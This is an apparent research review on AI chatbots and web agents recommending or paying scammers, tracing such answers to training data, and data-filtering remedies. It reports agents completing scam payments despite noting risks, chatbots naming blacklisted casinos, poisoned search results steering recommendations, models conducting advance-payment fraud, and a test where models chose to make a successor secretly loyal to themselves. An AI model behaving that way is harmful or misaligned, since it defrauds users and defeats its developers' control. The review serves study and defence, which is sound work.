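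Many of the reporters' prompts asked for something that licensed casinos can't offer, such as play without age checks or outside Gamstop, a British program that lets people with gambling problems block themselves from licensed sites. All seven chatbots recommended sites in reply to the Gamstop question. But some failures followed more ordinary questions. When reporters in Greece asked ChatGPT for casinos with the best bonuses and fast payouts, it recommended ten, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist.

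Some replies included warnings. ChatGPT told British players to do their own safety checks before joining an offshore site. In France, Copilot listed ten casinos without identity checks but said it did not encourage their use and mentioned the risk of fraud. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed casinos. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illegal behavior and had given facts and lawful alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the ten blacklisted casinos in Greece. The Guardian, which took part in the investigation, tested five of the chatbots. CARE's *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026), from a British campaigning charity, reports that only two of the five told users what to do if they were worried about their gambling.

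An unlicensed casino isn't necessarily a fraud, although its customers have less protection if it cheats them. The published results also don't separate answers produced without web search from those that used it. Microsoft said Copilot draws on various websites, so at least some of these recommendations probably came from search results.

The closest evidence on health products and financial services comes from *GEOHunter*, the study of paid promotional articles in China. Of the articles about lesser-known clients, 17% promoted health products and 14% promoted financial services. A typical article has a question as its title, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best, and ranks the client first.

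To see whether these articles reach users, the researchers asked nine AI assistants with live search the kinds of questions the articles are written to answer. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. They also chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight of the assistants for recommendations in each client's category. The answers named the client 52% of the time, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category. Some clients may have been popular anyway, so the 52% doesn't measure the articles' effect.

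A Chinese television program offers more direct evidence that paid articles can change recommendations. *GEOHunter* reports that the national consumer-rights broadcast of March 2026 showed a service promoting a nonexistent product. Within days, major assistants were recommending the product as the best in its category. A scammer selling a worthless cure could presumably pay for the same service.

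None of these studies reports how chatbots respond to someone who has herpes, needs a quick loan or wants to recover stolen bitcoin. Jia and colleagues' test of disputed medical claims comes closest for health, but they asked whether treatments work, not whom to contact. A simple test would be to ask current models several hundred such questions, with and without search, and count how often they name a fraudulent service, warn about one or refuse to answer.

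### Agents on scam sites

Newer systems can also pay a scammer on the user's behalf. Wu and colleagues tested six 2026 models as web agents, programs that click, type and buy things in a browser. They rebuilt 363 reported scam sites on their own computers, so no real money or data was at risk. They then gave each agent an ordinary task on each site, such as booking a rental. Every task began on the scam site, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would recommend the site.

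In 75% of 2,262 attempts, the agent stopped and warned the user. In 22% it completed the payment or other harmful step, and in the rest it did neither. The rate of harmful steps ranged from 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table shows the rate for each type of fraud.

| Type of fraud | Lowest rate among the six models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 11% | 58% |
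| Goods that never arrive | 16% | 49% |
| Fake reviews and endorsements | 6% | 28% |
| Fees in advance, as for a fake loan | 10% | 27% |
| Stealing login details | 4% | 10% |

Fake testimonials did not seem to make the scams more convincing to the agents. When the researchers removed invented reviews, trust seals and staff pages from some of the sites, the agents fell for the scams 5 percentage points more often, although this difference could be due to chance. The agents may have treated the fake praise as a warning sign. But some kinds of fake praise appeared only on the scam sites in this test, which could have made them a more reliable clue than they are on the real web.

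When the researchers asked the agents directly whether a site was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. They also mislabeled up to 9% of the legitimate sites as scams, depending on the model. In 45% of the attempts that ended in a harmful step, the agent had first noted a specific risk. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which according to the site would not count toward the rent, and then paid it. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason.

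In a follow-up with three of the models, the researchers added a sentence to the user's request saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. This cut the rate of harmful steps by 24 percentage points and the share of tasks completed on legitimate sites by 3 points. The warning might do less on real scam sites, because the researchers made every fake site show evidence of the fraud before the final step, while a real scam shop that never ships its goods may look normal until after the customer has paid.

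## How can a bad recommendation be traced to training data?

Suppose a chatbot tells a user with herpes to write to a particular healer, or puts a scam address into a program. The model may have learned the name or address in pretraining, but that is only one of four possible explanations. The model could have:

- memorized it from the training data;
- invented something plausible that a fraudster also registered, before or afterwards;
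- copied it, or worked it out, from the prompt; or
- found it by live web search.

The company that runs a chatbot often adds instructions to the prompt that users never see. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), prompts nudged ten open models toward sponsored options, and the models recommended a payday lender to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials. A payday lender isn't necessarily fraudulent, but someone who saw only the answers could easily blame the training data.

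### Telling the explanations apart

Two of the explanations are easy to test. If the name disappears when the tester turns off live search, it came from search. If it disappears when the tester removes every hint of it from the prompt, it came from the prompt. To tell whether the model remembered the name or invented it, the tester also needs to know when the fraudster registered the site and whether the exact name or address is in the training corpus.

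| Explanation | Live search off | Hints removed from the prompt | Date of registration | Exact string in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Still appears | Still appears | Before the training cutoff | Present |
| Invented | Still appears | Still appears | Before or after the cutoff | Usually absent |
| Taken from the prompt | Still appears | Disappears | Any | Present or absent |
| Found by search | Disappears | May still appear | Any | Present or absent |

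If a domain was registered after the model's training cutoff, that is strong evidence against memorization, as with the two-month-old address used to empty the trader's wallet. An earlier date is much weaker evidence for memorization, because a model can generate the same name that a scammer chose independently. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research team, sent two language models 685,339 queries about the web addresses of 913 brands. The models produced 2.1 million addresses, and the team confirmed that more than 13,000 were malicious. About 250,000 of the invented domains were still unregistered. In some cases the team predicted a domain 18 to 51 days before an attacker registered it, so the model can't have learned it from the attacker's site.

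A domain's registration date can also be misleading. If a small business lets its domain lapse and a scammer buys it, the registration will look recent even though the model learned the address from legitimate pages. The address will also be in the corpus, so a tester has to read the matching pages and not just count them.

A match is stronger evidence of memorization when the string is hard to guess. A model can often guess a shop's web address from its name alone, but the chance of guessing a particular random ten-digit phone number is one in 10 billion. If a model without search gives a healer's correct WhatsApp number, and the prompt didn't contain it, the model almost certainly memorized the number.

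Researchers can also measure how often a model names a brand by chance. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, invented brands and put them into saved search results for 225 real products. Without search results, the models named the invented brand in 5 of 1,680 trials, or 0.3%. When the invented brand replaced the real one in the top three results, the rate was 13% to 74%, depending on the model. Almost all of these recommendations must therefore have come from the search results.

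### What the audits tested

Chen and colleagues conclude from Scam2Prompt that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. Their main tests used no live search, so the models couldn't have found the addresses that way. They also reported separate results for requests that named no known scam site. But they didn't publish the sites' registration dates or search a corpus for the addresses, so they can't tell memorized addresses from invented ones.

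A web address in a model's answer may also come from the prompt. In the Bitcoin mixer example, the service's name is itself a web address. With mixer.example standing in for that name, GPT-4o mini wrote api.mixer.example, GPT-4o wrote api.mixer.example/v1, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote mixer.example/api/v1. All three follow common patterns for programming interfaces, so a model could build them from the name in the prompt alone. If the models had memorized a real address from the mixer's documentation, they would probably have agreed on it.

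Similarly, across the whole audit, all four original models had 2,029 malicious domains in common but only 1,119 full addresses. Chen and colleagues think the shared domains come from web pages that every large crawl collects. That may be true of many of them, but many of the requests named a scam site, and the models could all have copied the domain from the request.

The audit also found scam sites missing from both of the researchers' starting blocklists. The researchers argue that these sites had probably been active for over a year, because the models' training data ended by August 2024. This follows only if the models memorized the addresses, which is the point in question. Comparing the sites' registration dates with the training cutoffs would test this for the four original models, but the researchers list no cutoff for four of the seven newer ones, including GPT-5.

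Model size offers weak evidence about whether memorization explains bad recommendations. Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark on three sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. On requests that named no known scam site, the malicious rate was 31% for the model with 4 billion weights and about 40% for those with 12 billion and 27 billion. Larger models usually memorize more, so if memorization were the only cause, we would expect the rate to rise again between the two larger models. The researchers suggest that the smallest model had a lower rate because it wrote simpler programs with fewer addresses.

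Some of the addresses very likely come from training data, since scammers post their documentation on sites that crawlers visit, but we can't tell from the audit what share. Researchers could rerun it with the service names removed from the requests, and add requests about services that don't exist, such as a made-up payment company. The rate at which a model writes addresses for made-up services would show how often it guesses, and researchers could compare that with the rate of malicious addresses.

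Netcraft checked whether the login domains that models suggested were in use. Unused domains are evidence that the models made them up, although some may once have been real sites.

### Searching an open corpus

Anyone can search an open model's training data for the string. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts phrases of any length in trillions of tokens and retrieves the documents that contain them. It uses a suffix array, the kind of alphabetical list that Lee and colleagues used to find repeated passages. The index takes 7 bytes per token, so the 5 trillion indexed tokens need about 35 terabytes of storage, and FineWeb's 15 trillion would need about 105. A search can combine phrases, such as "herbal medicine" and "WhatsApp," to find documents that contain both. Another toolkit, *What's In My Big Data?*, also searches the data and counts duplicates, common phrases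 and sites.

An exact search for "Bitcoin" misses "Bitc0in", spelled with a zero, but the FineWeb2 index that Altemir Marinas and colleagues built also allows fuzzy search, which matches words despite small differences in spelling. Indexing 634 gigabytes of German text took them nearly eight hours, and every search took less than two seconds.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead of a search phrase and finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. For one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, including instruction-tuning examples. Tracing an average answer takes 4.5 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors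 and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

If an OLMo model recommended Dr. Tavoquin, his unusual name would help OLMoTrace find the testimonials. The rest of the story would be harder to match if spammers changed the details. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this problem with code. After the researchers renamed the variables in passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did. The new names split each passage into short fragments that also occur in many other documents.

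### From a match to a cause

A matching document may have had no effect on the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. Influence estimates try to measure the effect by approximating how the answer's probability would change if one document had been missing from the training data. The classic formula is:

*change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)*

Here *f* is the logarithm of the answer's probability, *θ* is the model's weights, *n* is the number of training documents, and *L(z, θ)* is the loss on document *z*. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, a list of how much a quantity changes with each weight. *H* describes how the gradient of the average loss changes with the weights. A large negative result means the answer would be much less likely without the document.

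Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much work as training on the whole corpus once, and *H* is far too large to store. Liu and colleagues call the method intractable for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) presents an approximation that needs less computation and tests it on a much smaller problem. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on a set of abstracts, picked out facts that it got right only afterwards, and checked whether the approximation could find the abstracts that stated those facts. For testimonials, researchers could first find candidates by phrase search and then estimate the influence of those documents alone.

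The most direct evidence comes from paired training runs, in which researchers train one model on the corpus and another on the same corpus without the suspect text, then compare their answers. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, like the smallest that Wei and colleagues trained, takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A processor that does 400 trillion operations per second would need about 420 hours, or around $1,000 at $2.50 an hour. With 8 billion weights and 500 billion tokens, the cost is 40 times higher. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-5, so outside researchers would have to compare much smaller models.

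### What fraud benchmarks measure

To compare two such models, researchers need a test of whether a model *recommends* frauds. Many recent benchmarks instead test whether a model can recognize or resist them, and a model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* tests how well models recognize real scams. General language models handled unfamiliar scams better than models fine-tuned for the task. The researchers attribute this partly to knowledge from pretraining.

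*Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2025) tested whether models recognize and resist fraud, using 8,564 fraudulent messages that a language model wrote from patterns in real cases. If a model asked for more details, it got up to three further messages, which added credibility, urgency and emotional appeals. In one setting the model advised a user about the message, and in the other it played the person who received it. GPT-4o identified and rejected 77% of fake job offers as an adviser but only 1% as the job seeker. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 86% to less than 1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 98% to 74%.

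Those models are old now, but the web agents that Wu and colleagues tested in 2026 show a similar gap between recognizing a scam and avoiding it. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, Claude Haiku 5.5 recognized 88% of the scam sites, the lowest share of the six models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognized 98%. Yet during ordinary tasks, Haiku completed the harmful step on 18% of the sites and DeepSeek on 35%. Across all six models, the agents went through with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

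*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether a model will commit fraud itself. Eight of ten models ran the conversation for a marketplace scam that takes a buyer's payment in advance, and recognizing the scam did not reliably stop them. The paper recommends scoring models by what happens to the buyer's money, because some that seldom refused did the buyer less harm than their refusal rates suggested.

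Luo and Chen's test does measure recommendation. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) also measured it in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, by putting fake pages into the search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. An attack counted as successful only if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service. Success rates ranged from 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31% with Gemini 3 Flash. The most effective attack, with an average success rate of 37%, used an official-looking page, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. Spam testimonials do something similar when they mention other people's comments about the same healer.

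Telling a model to be cautious can reduce harm, but it can also make recommendations worse. Wu and colleagues' one-sentence warning about scams sharply reduced harmful steps. But when Luo and Chen told models to be skeptical, closed-source models recommended the fake brands 24 points more often on average.

Both of these recommendation tests supply the fake product through search results, so they don't measure what a model learned in pretraining. Scam2Prompt's main tests exclude search, but they cover code generation rather than advice.

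### A study of fraudulent testimonials

Researchers could fill this gap with an open corpus and small models. They would first search the corpus for phrases that known testimonials share, such as "for his marvelous work in my life." Some matches will be warnings or jokes, so people would have to label a sample by hand. If 320 of 400 sampled matches are fraudulent testimonials, the estimated share among all matches is 80%, give or take 4 percentage points.

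A second, separate list of phrases helps estimate how many testimonials the search missed. Suppose that, after correcting for false matches, the first list matches 6,000 testimonials, the second matches 4,000, and 2,400 match both. The second list then matches 40% of the testimonials found with the first. If it also matches 40% of all testimonials, there are about 10,000, of which 2,400 match neither list. The true number is probably higher, because testimonials with one stock phrase tend to contain others.

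Next, the researchers would train two matched models, one with the testimonials and one without. They should delete only the testimonials and leave the articles above them, since removing whole pages would also remove honest health information. They could replace the testimonials with ordinary comments of the same length so that both models train on the same amount of text. A third model could train on a corpus with each testimonial repeated 100 times, to check that the test can detect an effect. All three would then get the same instruction tuning.

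Finally, the researchers would ask each model for advice without live search. Some questions would be plain, some would assume that a cure exists, and some would name a healer from the corpus. Graders who don't know which model wrote an answer would mark whether it endorses a fraudulent service, merely mentions one or warns against it. The test also needs questions about genuine services, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Chen, Ren and colleagues found in a side test that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents, in 8 of 10 cases when the search results contained no fake pages.

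The number of answers needed depends on how small a difference the study should detect. Suppose the model without the testimonials endorses a fraud in 1% of its answers (*p₁*) and the model with them does so in 2% (*p₂*). For an 80% chance of detecting this rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real difference, each model must give *n* answers:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

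*n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300*

On average, the researchers would then be comparing about 23 endorsements with 46. Detecting a change in rarer endorsements takes far more answers, about 23,500 from each model for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so asking 230 questions ten times each is not as good as asking 2,300 different ones. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, to about 8,500 per model.

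Two models can give different advice just because they started from different random weights, and collecting more answers from them can't correct for this. The researchers would need several pairs of models, each pair with its own starting weights. If the testimonials had no effect, the difference would go in the same direction in all six of six pairs only about 3% of the time. Training six pairs of the smallest models would cost about $12,000.

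## Does cleaner training data make models more trustworthy?

Removing text about a subject can keep a model from learning facts about it, but doesn't reliably make the model behave better. None of the controlled studies so far was designed to remove spam or fraud, so they provide only indirect evidence about fake testimonials.

### Removing one subject

Filtering has worked best on dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, mostly from DCLM. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents that might contain knowledge useful for biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage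 of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of this knowledge, while their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed. They also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

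A healer's name and WhatsApp number are also precise facts that occur in few documents. If a filter removed all those documents, the model could not learn the number from training. But the filtered biology models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A model that had never seen Dr. Tavoquin's name in training could likewise recommend him if a live search returned his testimonial.

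The researchers also tried to replace true knowledge with false. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 biology documents to include errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the errors, which Claude made up separately for each document, did not form a coherent false belief. This is only slightly reassuring about testimonials, because thousands of them repeat the same claim.

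### Removing everything harmful

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested a broader filter on models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (highly unsafe), then trained one model on all the text and another on only the pages that scored 0. They trained further models with added text that they had made from the unsafe pages.

All the models then had the same instruction tuning, which included training to refuse harmful requests, and afterwards they almost never complied with such requests. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on grade-school math problems. The problems are harmless, but this kind of fine-tuning tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the math fine-tuning.

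| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of mildly unsafe pages added | 33.6% |
| Dialogues that refuse harmful requests added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning labels on unsafe text added | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly worse. The researchers think it never learned how to respond to unsafe text because it had not seen any. They also warn that dropping so many pages can leave a model with less factual knowledge.

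Fraud was a small part of this study. The refusal dialogues include requests for help with fraud, and the scoring guide gives a 4 to detailed medical or financial advice that could lead to harm, so the Tavoquin testimonial would probably have scored above 0. But the web text came from FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier had already removed most spam pages. The tests also measured whether a model obeys harmful requests, and a model could refuse them all and still give a sick person bad advice.

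O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked for biology and not here because it works for precise knowledge from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. If they are right, a filter could keep a model from learning Dr. Tavoquin's phone number but would not stop it from treating customers' stories as medical evidence.

### Training without a filter

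The case against filtering is strongest for developers with a lot of computing power. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) conclude in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computing power, "the best data filter is no data filter." They drew random samples from 240 trillion tokens of pre-2023 Common Crawl text and made five filtered versions of the smallest sample, which had 670 million tokens. The loosest filter required only a few common English words and kept 50% of the text, while the full DCLM pipeline kept 2.1%.

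The researchers trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped, to find the lowest loss each version could reach. They measured loss on three collections of fairly clean text: C4, FineWeb-Edu and the AI-written Cosmopedia.

With little computation, the raw text gave the worst results. For models with at least 330 million weights and enough training, it gave better results than all five filtered versions. A model with only 15 million weights showed no sign of doing better on raw text than on four of the filtered versions. Scarcity is part of the explanation, since 2.1% of the sample is 14 million tokens, which a model soon uses up. But the raw text still gave better results when the DCLM version had 100 million tokens.

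Junk text even helped a large model. The researchers added other web pages with their words in random order, and after enough training the 330-million-weight model did better with most amounts of this text than without it. They suggest that a large model can process bad text in parts of its network that do not interfere with the rest. But the model must first recognize the bad text, and the shuffled pages gave no advantage on the first word of a document, where the model has no earlier words to use. A fluent fraudulent testimonial is much harder to tell from honest text than a page of shuffled words.

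For the full 240 trillion tokens, the researchers predict that raw text would overtake text filtered with the RefinedWeb filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs, 5 × 10²⁶. The prediction is a long extrapolation, because their largest sample had 10 billion tokens, about 1/24,000 of the full collection. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computation is limited.

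The study measured loss and performance on three easy benchmarks covering everyday physics, school science and social situations. It did not measure honesty, and none of the models were instruction-tuned. A model that predicts educational pages very well can also predict that a testimonial will end in praise for the healer.

Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn falsehoods from text that looks normal, such as many copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen," but they argue that such text is rare. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. This finding may not apply to topics like Dr. Tavoquin, which almost nobody except spammers writes about, because exam questions have settled answers that many pages repeat.

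A simple model in the paper's appendix helps to show why this matters. It treats an answer as a vote among the training documents most similar to the question. Suppose a share *p* of the votes supports the truth, and the filter keeps false documents at *r* times the rate at which it keeps true ones. The true share after filtering is then:

*p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) × r)*

The FineWeb-Edu classifier kept about 3% of the text on spam pages and 15% of all text, so we assume that *r*, the rate at which spam survives filtering relative to other text, is 0.2. If 95% of the relevant documents say that herpes has no cure, filtering raises the true share to 99%, which makes little difference. If Dr. Tavoquin has 19 testimonials and one warning, filtering raises the true share from 5% to 21%, and the testimonials still outnumber the warning. If those testimonials are in comments that survive as often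 as the warning does, *r* is 1 and the true share stays at 5%.

### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Some bad text in pretraining data may make later training more effective. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of each model's training data. The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic.

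One of these, steering, changes the model's internal activations while it writes. The researchers first find a direction in the activations that separates toxic text from other text, then push the activations away from the toxic side. Another, DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The table shows the models' average toxicity on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
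|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Request in the prompt to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every correction. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. Strong steering did more damage to general language ability. Toxic text was easier to distinguish inside the model that had seen more of it. Steering generally worked less well when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

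This result might partly carry over to fraud. A model probably needs to see some scams to recognize them, and these models got better at detecting toxic text as the 4chan share grew. But toxicity is usually visible in the wording, whereas the Tavoquin testimonial differs from an honest patient's story mainly in whether it is true. Training on more testimonials could help a model recognize the style, and a developer could then steer the model away from it. That steering would also affect honest patients' stories, and it wouldn't teach the model which clinics are real.

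Current models don't seem to lack examples of scams. The web agents that Wu and colleagues tested recognized nearly all the scam sites when asked directly, yet still fell for some of them. More scam text would mostly train these agents to do something they already do well. Consumer warnings may also teach recognition more safely than raw testimonials, because they describe the scam and label it as a scam.

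### Adding good examples

Adding good text can work better than removing bad text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model behaves worse after training on text about AI systems that behave badly. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. For the other two, they added invented articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the training text, which showed AI systems making bad decisions for one model and good decisions for the other.

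In the test, each model played an AI assistant and chose between two actions. In one example, the model could make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before instruction tuning. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | New situations |
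|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, which is some evidence against the idea that it works only for knowledge. Adding good examples helped much more, and the benefit lasted through instruction tuning. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. Average scores on seven ability benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points.

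However, the study tested only which of two options a model chooses when a question describes a situation. It did not test advice to users or include questions about fraud. Tice and colleagues also say their models were too small for more realistic tests, such as long tasks with tools.

Developers could easily build a version for fraud by adding documents in which a user mentions a miracle healer, a lender who wants a fee in advance or a hacker who promises to recover stolen bitcoin, and an assistant explains why the user shouldn't pay. In the late-stage experiment, about 500 million tokens of added text were enough. Unlike a filter, this approach wouldn't depend on finding every testimonial. It might also work for healers whose names appear only after training, since the documents would teach the model about the kind of offer rather than specific names.

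### Remedies aimed at spam

Most comment spam reaches the corpus because the pipeline treats an article and its comments as one document. Graf and colleagues suggest either dropping comments during text extraction or filtering them under separate rules. This should be feasible for many sites, because 85.2% of the pages on which they found comments run on WordPress and so have its page layout.

Dropping all comments from the training data takes almost no computation, but it also removes honest advice and corrections, including warnings about healers. Filtering comments separately would keep some of these, but the filter would make more errors on short comments. Neither option affects testimonials published as their own blog pages. Graf and colleagues tested neither option.

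*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filters that work on single tokens, which could in principle remove a testimonial and keep the article around it. As training computation grew, models trained on filtered data fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subject. The filter was meant to do this, but the same effect would be a problem if a testimonial filter also removed honest text about herpes.

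Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This would reduce spam from neglected sites, but it would also penalize a library's article for the comments below it. Labeling each comment, for example as "reader comment, posted without an account," would be more precise, but it would add a few tokens to each comment and require the page's HTML. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model can learn to take in less from a source tagged as unreliable, but nobody has tried this with real comments.

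Their third suggestion is to compare captures of the same page from different crawls and flag comments that appeared in between. On a ten-year-old blog post, a burst of new comments about lottery spells would stand out. The method would miss spam already present at the first capture and flag honest late comments too. It also needs at least two captures of a page and a program to match their text. They didn't test this method either.

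A simpler version would keep the oldest capture of each page, whereas the Olmo 3 pipeline keeps the newest. That should require little extra computation, since the pipeline already groups the copies, but the corpus would lose later corrections.

Another remedy is to label scams as scams instead of deleting them, so the model can still learn what they look like. Maini and colleagues tested this for unsafe text. They inserted a warning token at about 5% of positions, chosen at random, in unsafe pages. As the trained model writes, a program checks how likely each possible continuation is to lead to the warning token and discards the half most likely to do so. With labels in pretraining, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded after the math fine-tuning, compared with about 30% when the researchers added labels only during instruction tuning.

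Li and colleagues compared two older methods of labeling text for toxicity. One adds a toxicity score to each text, and the other adds a sentence that labels the text as toxic or non-toxic. On one test, the methods cut toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, respectively, but on another they cut it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

Labeling fraud would require a good detector. The closest existing tool is HarmFormer, a small classifier that Mendu and colleagues trained on the GPT-4o labels from their audit. Like HarmFormer, a fraud detector would have to distinguish promotion from discussion, so that it doesn't flag consumer warnings. In a test set, HarmFormer found 57% of the pages with ideological harm, a category that includes health disinformation, and 36% of the pages it flagged for this harm were false alarms. It also processes at most 1,024 tokens at once, so a developer would have to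 split long pages to reach the comments.

Larger models also make mistakes. When Maini and colleagues tested language models as scorers, one rated a student's robotic sunglasses clearly unsafe because of "potential radiation exposure." Missed scams are also a problem, because a model that learns to expect warnings on scams may treat a testimonial without one as more reliable.

Developers could also have a model rewrite the scams. Graf and colleagues found that an ordinary paraphrase often keeps a planted claim, so the rewriting model has to add context. Maini and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model turn unsafe pages into lessons, podcasts and conversations that explain the danger, producing over 100 billion tokens. A Tavoquin testimonial could become a warning that names him, perhaps the only one in the corpus. But if the model misjudged a page, it could invent a warning about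 an honest clinic.

Rewriting needs the most computation of these remedies. A model uses about two operations per weight for each token it processes or generates, so rewriting all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb with an 8-billion-weight model would take about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. At 400 trillion operations per second and $2.50 per processor-hour, this would cost more than $800,000. The actual cost would probably be a good deal higher, because processors run less efficiently when generating text than when training. Rewriting only the pages that a detector flags would cost far less.

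| Remedy | What it would catch | Main drawback | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate comments from articles | Comment spam | Loses some honest comments | No |
| Mark sources | Text from places where anyone can post | Also marks honest posts | With artificial text, not real comments |
| Compare captures of a page | Comments added after the first capture | Misses older spam | No |
| Label scams | Any scam that a detector finds | Missed scams may look more reliable | For toxic and unsafe text |
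| Rewrite scams as warnings | Any scam that a detector finds | Most computation, and possible false warnings | For unsafe text |
| Add examples of good advice | Possibly scams with new names | Small loss of general ability | For AI conduct |

Separating comments from articles looks like the best first step because it needs little computation and would let developers label or rewrite one comment without changing the article. Scams found by live search would still require address checks.
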